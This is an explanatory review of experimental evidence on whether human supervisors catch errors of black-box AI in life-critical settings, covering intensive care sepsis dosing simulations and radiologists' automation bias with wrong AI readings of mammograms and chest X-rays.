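# Can human supervisors catch the errors of black-box AI in life-critical decisions? The experimental evidence

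## What is a human supervisor asked to do, and how is success measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the supervisor, checks an AI system's outputs and intervenes when they are wrong. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces rely on supervisors in settings where a mistake can kill. The supervisor can accept, change or stop an output before it takes effect, or take over from the system.

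A typical case is the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that organs begin to fail, and doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a hospital simulation in which a doctor examines a patient with sepsis and reads the charts, and a nurse then asks how much of each treatment to give for the next hour. An AI system suggests a dose, which the doctor can prescribe, adjust or ignore. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients whose sepsis progresses to septic shock die in hospital. Specialists still dispute the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

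### Black boxes and three ways of supervising them

A system is a black box to a doctor who sees its output but cannot follow how the system reached it. One example is the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states, and produces a dose for that block. An engineer with the code could retrace those steps, but a doctor who sees only the dose cannot.

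Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that many of the explanations shown on screen are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and that they do not reproduce the model's own calculation. A supervisor given such an explanation still has to judge the output by comparing it with their own reading of the patient or by recalling how the system has performed before.

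How much chance they have to do so depends on the arrangement. In the strictest one, no output takes effect until the supervisor approves it, as with the sepsis dose. In a looser one, the system runs by itself while the supervisor monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong, as a driver does in a car that steers itself. In the loosest, the supervisor takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle, and may have been paying attention to something else until then. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this a handover and note that it works only if the person understands the situation well enough to take control safely.

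Policy writers often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the monitor a human "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This is a manager's role, distinct from taking over in an emergency.

A single service can move from one form of supervision to another. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the service sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. If the rules fail to flag a mistaken renewal, the result is a silent failure, meaning an error the system gives no warning of. Even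 a diligent doctor can't catch it in time, because the doctor never sees the renewal.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for an effective supervisor from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The supervisor must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (awake and sober, for instance), and want to do the job properly. In most laboratory experiments, supervisors can intervene and are largely assumed to be alert and well-intentioned, so the experiments mainly test whether they recognise that an output is wrong.

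### Catch rate and false override rate

Having a human supervisor does not prove that outcomes improve. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, therefore calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness (EDPS, 2025). To measure this effect, researchers have to count what supervisors do with right outputs as well as wrong ones.

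Wrong machine outputs cause two kinds of human error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Some patients then received drugs they did not need. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. Both errors stem from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

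The opposite mistake is to overturn a correct output. Each decision therefore falls into one of four cells. In the table, *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, so its reliability is 1 − *e*. The supervisor stops or changes a share *c* of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and a share *f* of the correct ones (the false override rate).

| | Supervisor lets the output stand | Supervisor stops or changes it |
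|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error: *e*(1 − *c*) | Caught error: *e·c* |
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance: (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) | False override: (1 − *e*)*f* |

A catch rate (*c*) means little without the false override rate (*f*), because somebody who rejects everything scores 100% on both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the supervisor's task as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. In this account, a supervisor gathers cues until the evidence of a fault passes some threshold. A more suspicious supervisor has a lower threshold, which raises both *c* and *f*. Raising *c* without raising *f* requires better cues or more skill at noticing them. An experiment that reports only how many errors people caught therefore can't show whether they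 were better at detecting errors or just more suspicious.

### When supervision reduces harm

Suppose that a missed error does harm *H* and that overturning a right output does harm *K*. Without a supervisor, the average harm per output is *e·H*. A supervisor removes *e·c·H* of this by catching errors and adds (1 − *e*)·*f·K* by overturning outputs that were right. Supervision reduces harm when

*e·c·H* > (1 − *e*)·*f·K*

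Engineers have long reasoned this way. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule takes into account how often failures occur, how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions.

A system that is wrong 5% of the time produces 50 wrong outputs in 1,000. A supervisor with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4% would catch 30 of those errors, miss 20, and overturn 38 of the 950 right outputs. That makes 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the AI alone, so by a simple count of errors the supervisor has made matters worse.

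The result changes when errors are weighted by harm. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the AI alone causes 500 units of harm. The supervised system causes 238, of which 200 come from missed errors and 38 from false overrides. With these rates, supervision reduces total harm if a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false override (38 divided by 30).

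That threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. With the same supervisor and 1% of outputs wrong, a missed error must be 6.6 times as harmful as a false override before supervision does more good than harm. With 0.1% wrong, it must be about 67 times as harmful, because there are fewer errors to catch but almost as many correct outputs to overturn. A supervisor who reduces harm when overseeing a mediocre system can therefore increase it when overseeing an excellent one, unless their false overrides also become rarer or do very little harm. Often they do little harm. Overturning a correct reading may only lead to a second scan, but a driver who brakes hard for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash.

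The condition assumes that a right decision replaces every caught error, but a doctor who rightly refuses a dangerous dose may still prescribe a bad one. According to a summary by MITRE, an American research organisation, Curry and Gai in 1976 split the response to a system failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it, and people can go wrong at any of these steps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) separates detection from correction in a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, where software flags suspect payments and reviewers try to correct them. When the share of genuine flagged errors that reviewers corrected fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target with a combination of AI and ordinary review fell from 27 to 24.

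We can fix the formula by multiplying *c* by the share of caught errors that the supervisor then corrects. If that share is 80% in the worked example, and a bad replacement does as much harm as the original error, the supervised total rises from 238 to 298, still well below 500.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a related simplification. Its formal model equates the probability that a failure does harm with the probability that someone or something carries out the failed output. The two are equal only if a failed output always does harm when carried out and never does harm otherwise. In practice, errors also differ in severity, but a catch rate gives a tenfold overdose and a slight one the same weight. A supervisor who stops the serious errors and lets the small ones through therefore does more good than the catch rate suggests.

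### Two standards of success

The harm condition compares the supervised system with the AI working alone, but many people think instead of a comparison with a human working without AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with heart sounds, sets out both. Supervision may count as successful if the supervised system beats the AI alone, or if it does no worse than the unaided human.

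A supervised system must do better than the AI alone to justify keeping the person, and at least as well as unaided humans to justify bringing in the AI. It can easily pass one test and fail the other. In the worked example, the supervised system does 238 units of harm and the AI alone does 500, so the system clearly passes the first test. But if doctors without any AI would have made only 20 serious errors in the same 1,000 cases, at ten units of harm each, they would have done 200 units of harm, and patients would have been better off without the system.

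The disagreement can also go the other way. Sánchez's review describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that produces text). The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to the model therefore did no measurably worse than unaided doctors, but they scored 16 points below the model alone. They could consult GPT-4 but were not asked to approve its answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about supervision.

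The same pattern holds across a much larger literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the human or the AI. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), had found much the same with mostly older kinds of AI. It calls an improvement on the human "augmentation" and an improvement on both "synergy", and notes that studies tend to measure augmentation while the public tends to expect synergy. Results vary enormously between experiments, and most of the tasks were nothing like a life-critical decision, so the averages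 are poor predictors for any particular hospital. But they do give readers a reason to check whether a study compared the combination with the human alone or also with the AI alone before accepting its claim of success.

The AI-alone standard is especially hard to meet when the AI is very reliable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on an automated aid as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as they should. They still overrule it too often, and as the aid improves, the pair falls further below the best performance it could achieve.

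### How the experiments are built

Real failures are scarce, and the truth about them often emerges late. Researchers therefore plant errors, inserting wrong outputs to see whether the supervisor catches them. Many go further and invent all of the AI's outputs. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* that with a real model, the cases it gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right, which makes it impossible to tell whether people erred because the advice was bad or because the case was hard. Planting errors removes this confusion, but if real systems fail mostly on cases that humans also find hard, errors planted in ordinary cases will be easier to spot than real ones, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

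Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors with identical information about a simulated patient chose widely different doses before they saw any advice. When experts differ that much, researchers can confidently label an output unsafe only if it is plainly unsafe. For the eye-tracking experiment, researchers first tested the six sepsis cases on other doctors and found 93% agreement with their labels of safe and unsafe. This testing makes the score trustworthy, but it probably also favours blatant errors over the borderline ones that a supervisor on a ward might miss, which again inflates the catch rate.

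The frequency of planted errors can affect what share of them supervisors catch. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which the supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. The rate was set high for statistical reasons, since at 5% each radiologist would have seen only two errors. But people are bad at finding rare things. Matzen and colleagues had online workers look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a mock AI drawing a box around what it identified as the T. When the box was on the wrong letter and there was no T, the mistake was easy to see, and participants whose AI was right half the time almost always noticed it. Those whose AI was right 95% of the time noticed significantly less often. A follow-up experiment with different mixtures of errors showed only a downward trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction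 suggests that experiments with many errors overstate what supervisors would catch in practice. The first ten suggestions in the mammography study were all correct, to build the readers' confidence in the system, which would tend to make them catch fewer errors.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because people make mistakes without AI, and a missed error shows the AI's influence only if an unaided person would have done better. In Matzen and colleagues' baseline, unaided participants found about 74% of the targets. Participants whose mock AI had failed to mark a target were less likely to find it. Other researchers keep the wrong advice constant and vary whether they attribute it to an AI or a person, with conflicting results. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice damaged doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI" or a "human expert",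 so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. But *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when they believed an AI had given it.

An easier way to get a baseline is to have participants record an answer, see the AI's output and then answer again. This shows exactly who changed their mind. But answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves, which designers of oversight have proposed as a remedy for automation bias. If it works at all, measuring the baseline this way raises the catch rate.

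Experiments also differ in how closely they resemble the job. Many use a vignette, which is a written description of a case. Vignettes are cheap and give every participant the same facts. Physical simulations are more realistic. In the eye-tracking study, for example, the doctor examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse. But neither format usually reproduces the conditions that *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* associates with the most missed errors: a system that has generally been reliable, several tasks at once and the end of a shift. The absence of those conditions should raise catch rates, as should the practice of excluding careless participants. Matzen and colleagues excluded 82 of 669 people from one experiment for inattention or poor accuracy. That is a sensible precaution with anonymous online workers, but employers cannot retroactively exclude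 the decisions of inattentive staff.

Artificial settings can also lower the catch rate. A vignette leaves out the patient's appearance and the presence of colleagues, either of which might have revealed the error. Participants also have less reason to double-check, because their mistakes harm no one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments in which non-experts performed a simulated medical task, found no difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives, and its discussion suggests that participants may have given the two equal weight. Doctors usually give more weight to false negatives because they know the harm a missed disease can do.

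## Do intensive care doctors stop dangerous treatment advice?

Most intensive care doctors stop dangerous treatment advice, at least when the danger is blatant and they have time to think. The main evidence is a sepsis simulation at Imperial College London, published in February 2025 as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients, making 228 decisions in total. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones.

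### How the simulation worked

The doctors prescribed fluid, which adds to the volume of blood in circulation, and the vasopressor noradrenaline, which narrows the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave blood pressure so low that organs fail. Too much fluid builds up in the body and also damages organs, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

After assessing the patient, each doctor chose an hourly dose of each drug and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. Then they saw the AI's doses and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The catch rate is based on answers to this hypothetical question, which the researchers added because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking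 it dangerous.

The researchers, not a real AI, wrote all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to build some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, one simulated patient with an infection that had damaged her heart valves was receiving 0.04 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram of body weight per minute. The unsafe recommendation for her was 0.47, almost twelve times as much.

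In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind.

### Was the catch rate 83% or 92%?

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%), or about 63 unsafe and 44 safe recommendations. About 13 extreme doses would therefore have gone through if the doctor's answer had been final.

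The paper's abstract gives a more flattering comparison, with 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected against 29% of safe ones, but the two percentages are calculated differently. The 92% includes cases in which the doctor let the unsafe dose stand but asked for senior help, on the assumption that the senior would most likely reject it. The 29% leaves such requests out, although doctors also asked for help in 36% of the safe cases. The 92% should instead be compared with the share of safe doses that doctors stopped, escalated or both. The published figures don't show how often doctors did both, so that share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who stopped a safe dose also asked for help, to 65%, if nobody did.

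Counting a request for help as a catch also assumes that the senior doctor would stop the unsafe dose. Senior doctors in the experiment stopped 83% of the unsafe doses they saw. If they did equally well with the seven or so cases in question, the overall catch rate would be about 90%. It could be lower, because a dose that misled one doctor may well mislead another. Doctors also had reasons to ask for help other than suspicion of the AI. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation.

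Requests for help mattered most for junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, but chance could easily explain the difference. (These figures are a little too low to average to the overall 83%, so one of them is probably off by a point or two.) Juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. With those requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. The juniors' result depends on having a senior to ask, and the researchers suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only where senior advice is available.

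The nurse followed a script and argued against whatever the doctor had decided, but doctors kept their original decision in 95% of cases. The nurse told doctors who had stopped the unsafe dose that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had, and that the family might later ask why staff had gone against it. With doctors who had let the dose through, the nurse raised doubts about the AI instead. Only two doctors changed their minds. Both were junior, and both abandoned a correct decision to stop the dose. No doctor who had accepted an unsafe dose reversed that decision, but at the overall catch rate there would have been only about six such doctors, so this is weak evidence about whether a sceptical colleague can help.

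### What the false overrides cost

Supervision reduces harm when *e·c·H* > (1 − *e*)·*f·K*, as the previous section explained. If a missed unsafe dose and a stopped safe dose do equal harm, *H* and *K* cancel out. With the catch rate and false override rate from the simulation, the condition becomes

0.83*e* > 0.29(1 − *e*), which gives *e* > 0.29 / (0.83 + 0.29) ≈ 0.26

If stopping a safe dose does as much harm as missing an unsafe one, the AI must be wrong more than about 26% of the time for these doctors to do more good than harm. The simulated AI was wrong a third of the time, which is above that threshold, but no hospital would knowingly buy such a system. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the doctors would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones in every 1,000, but also about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Nearly seven in eight interventions would stop a safe dose, and supervision would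 do more good than harm only if missing an unsafe dose did at least 6.6 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

Real systems may make gross errors less often than that. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazardous decisions in sepsis care, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. The AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, recommended one of the four in about 2% of 984,269 data points from intensive care records. At that error rate, missing an unsafe dose would have to do about 17 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. The four hazards do not cover every bad dose, so the system's full error rate is probably higher and the required ratio lower.

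Even a ratio of 17 may be realistic, because an extreme dose of vasopressor can kill, while stopping a safe dose need not hurt the patient. The doctor prescribes another treatment instead, and in sepsis several may be acceptable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) asked five specialists to rate 14 to 16 treatment plans for each of six complicated patients. For every patient, the panel judged three or more plans at least somewhat likely to help.

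This defence works only if the doctor's dose is as good as the AI's. A hospital would presumably install such a system because it expected better doses than its doctors would choose. If the AI's doses are better, each false override loses some of that benefit, and the loss is greater when the AI's advantage is greater. The Imperial researchers describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma": a system that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend doses that doctors would not have chosen, and the doctors must somehow tell the better ones from the harmful ones. The doctor's replacement dose may also be unsafe. In the records that Festor and colleagues examined, doctors had made one of the four hazardous decisions in about 2.2% of data points, slightly more often than the AI Clinician, though some of them may have had good reasons that the records don't show.

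### How far the advice moved the doctors' own doses

A doctor can stop the AI's dose and still prescribe something different because of having seen it. To measure this, the researchers calculated

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The doctor has moved 50 ml across a 200 ml gap, so the influence is 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it in full.

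The AI's influence on doctors' doses did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This suggests that doctors discounted bad advice no more than good advice when setting their own doses, even though they could usually tell the two apart when asked whether to stop them. Moving the same fraction of the way towards the AI's dose also does more damage when the advice is extreme, because the dose changes by a larger amount. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour, against 80), but these figures are harder to interpret because some unsafe recommendations were dangerous only in their vasopressor dose.

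The finding is less alarming than it sounds because the doctors' final vasopressor doses stayed far from the dangerous ones. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment could track. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.04 from the safe one. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. With only 76 unsafe cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice.

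It is well established that AI advice changes the doses doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients they read about on a computer. Seeing the AI's doses shifted their fluid prescriptions by 90 ml an hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed produced a smaller shift, which could have been due to chance. Doctors' experience and enthusiasm for AI made little difference to how closely they followed its advice.

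### Would doctors catch as many errors on a real ward?

The Imperial researchers conclude that "the vast majority of unsafe AI recommendations are appropriately rejected by bedside clinicians", and that the study underlines the importance of human oversight. This is a fair description of what happened in the simulation, but several features of the experiment probably made the errors easier to catch than they would be in practice.

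The most important limitation is the size of the errors. Nagendran and colleagues write that they made the unsafe scenarios "deliberately extreme" to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The 83% of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped is therefore closer to a ceiling than to an average. If doctors let through one in six doses that were wildly wrong, they would presumably let through a larger share of doses that were only two or three times too high.

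Unsafe recommendations were also frequent, at a third of the total, compared with about 2% for the AI Clinician on the four hazards. The letter-search experiment suggested that people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

The doctors also had about 45 minutes for six patients and nothing else to attend to. They committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, and after every recommendation someone asked them directly whether they would stop it, a prompt that doctors on busy wards don't get.

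Finally, the doctors had a reason to be suspicious, because they knew from the briefing that the tool had done well on past patients' records but that nobody had tested it on new patients as they came in. This warning may help explain both the 83% and the 29%. Doctors who had used an approved tool for months without trouble would probably stop fewer doses of either kind.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If doctors' impressions of danger follow one bell curve for safe doses and another, equally wide, for unsafe ones, then stopping 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones puts the centres of the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Doctors who could tell the doses apart equally well, but trusted the tool enough to stop only 5% of the safe ones, would catch about 45% of the unsafe ones. The model is crude and the true figure could be well above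 or below that, but we clearly can't assume that trusting doctors would match the 83% catch rate of wary ones.

Other features of the simulation may have made bad advice harder to catch than it would be in practice. Intensive care doctors rarely prescribe hourly doses, as the simulation required. They usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it, so they may have found bad doses harder to recognise. The doctors also made only one decision for each patient. On a ward they could watch the patient's response and correct a mistake, although the patient would already have received the wrong dose.

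### Advice from a real model

In an experiment published in October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues used a working model's own mistakes instead of planted errors. They gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six vignettes based on real patients, with advice from a model trained on hospital records. In a statistical comparison on 6,928 past patients, following the model appeared to give better results overall than the decisions the patients' doctors had made. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, including those where the plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers chose their vignettes from complex cases. Doctors also found these hard, and without advice they picked a plan that a specialist panel had rated best only 47.1% of the time.

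Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment picked a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model's recommendation. They also did better than unaided doctors, but that difference could be due to chance.

They seem to have managed this by often adapting poor advice, for instance by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. Plans one step away from a poor recommendation were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further off. The doctors were not ignoring the model, since they chose its exact plan in 26.8% of cases, whereas unaided doctors chose that plan in 8.0%. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

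This makes the Imperial influence result look better, since moving partway towards a recommendation can be sensible. But it helps only when the recommendation is close to a good treatment. A dose partway towards a twelvefold overdose may still be dangerous. The American experiment also measured the quality of the doctors' choices rather than whether they stopped dangerous advice, so it gives no catch rate to compare with the 83%.

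A recent study outside intensive care had less encouraging results. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, each judged AI recommendations in 21 short cases and accepted half of the incorrect ones. The staff, cases and errors all differed from those at Imperial, so the gap between 50% and 83% has no single explanation.

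*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from patients' responses that an AI is wrong. Physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a medicine. In fact, all the patients were equally sensitive, and the physicians could have worked this out from the feedback they received. They still gave more doses to patients labelled "highly sensitive". Watching how a patient responds may therefore be a weaker safeguard against bad advice than doctors would expect.

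## Do doctors reading scans overrule a wrong AI reading?

Doctors reading scans often fail to overrule a wrong AI reading. In most of the experiments below, they reached the right answer in a fifth to two-thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong. Intensive care doctors, by comparison, stopped 83% of extreme drug doses. Many of the images were hard to read even without AI advice, so the doctors would have misread some of them anyway.

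### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported how 27 radiologists responded to suggestions they believed came from an AI. They rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a BI-RADS category helps determine what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis. After a 1 (nothing looks abnormal) or a 2 (a benign finding), a woman usually returns to routine screening. A 3 (probably benign) leads to another scan within months, and a 4 (suspicious) or 5 (very probably cancer) leads to a biopsy. Mistaking a 4 for a 3 can therefore delay the discovery of a cancer, while confusing a 1 with a 2 makes little difference.

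This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the first ten suggestions were correct and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a lower limit on the catch rate because it leaves out cases where a radiologist rejected the AI's wrong category but chose another wrong one. The middle column is the false override rate, since any change to a correct suggestion was a mistake. That rate was between 18% and 20% in all three groups.

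Someone who accepted every suggestion from the fictitious AI would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, at 71%. The moderately experienced rated 64% correctly and the inexperienced about 62%.

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much damage the wrong suggestions did. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions took away about 40 points and right ones added about 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions took away about 20. A baseline for the same 12 mammograms would also have shown whether those images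 were unusually difficult.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it was higher than the correct category. They may have seen this as the safer mistake, since an unnecessary biopsy is usually less harmful than a missed cancer.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice from an AI than to advice from a person. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

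The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. A doctor's professed scepticism about AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how well that doctor will supervise it.

Individual doctors differed widely. About 28% of radiologists correctly diagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice, and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. These shares imply that radiologists reached the correct diagnosis in about half of these cases, and the other doctors in about 38%.

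A more recent experiment did find an effect of the label. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had either a commercial AI or a radiologist read first. A second radiologist then saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. When the AI read first, the second reader corrected an error in 19.1% of readings if they knew it was an AI, and in 13.6% if the researchers concealed the first reader's identity. These are shares of all readings, most of which contained no error, so they are not catch rates. Disclosing the first reader's identity also made the final decision more likely to be right, which suggests that second readers were not just dismissing more marks indiscriminately.

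The two results are compatible. Sossavi and colleagues had given their second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so when readers saw the AI label, they knew what to look for. Doctors in the chest X-ray experiment could not tell from the word "AI" where the advice was likely to be wrong.

### Missed findings and false findings

When an AI misses a disease on a scan, the doctor may miss it too (an omission error), and when it marks a disease that isn't there, the doctor may accept the finding (a commission error). Two experiments measured both kinds of error against a baseline without AI.

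In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first time, they had no AI. The other three times, they saw supposed AI verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" that the researchers had made up, including four missed cancers and eight false findings. The results varied a little with how the researchers presented the verdicts and whether they said the verdicts would be kept on file.

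*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used errors that a commercial AI actually made. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and, six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked a false finding in another 14.

| Images the AI got wrong | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
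|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97% | 67–79% |
| Missed cancers, mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | 71% | 39% |
| False findings, chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 49% | 14–20% |
| False findings, mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | 21% | 39% |

In all the experiments, when the AI failed to mark a cancer, radiologists were less likely to find it than when they had no AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with the same pattern. When an earlier generation of mammography software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using the software detected it, compared with 46% of readers without the software. In the British experiment, eye tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on images where the AI had missed a cancer than they did without the AI, so they may have searched those images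 less thoroughly.

The results differed when the AI raised a false alarm. Chest radiologists ordered more unnecessary CT scans when the AI wrongly called a case abnormal, but mammography readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, even on images the AI had wrongly marked. One possible explanation is that the mammography software also showed a suspicion score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they already found suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, and two did with it. Practice may also have contributed, since all the readers saw the images without the AI first.

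Both experiments are small. Bernstein and colleagues' figures for missed cancers are based on only 20 readings per session. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the mammography readers had little experience working with AI.

Sossavi and colleagues' results also suggest that missed cancers are harder to catch than false findings. Their second readers corrected 193 of 394 false findings (49%) but 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). These counts combine the errors of human and AI first readers. The second readers also overturned about 5% of correct first readings.

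### Do newer experiments confirm the earlier figures?

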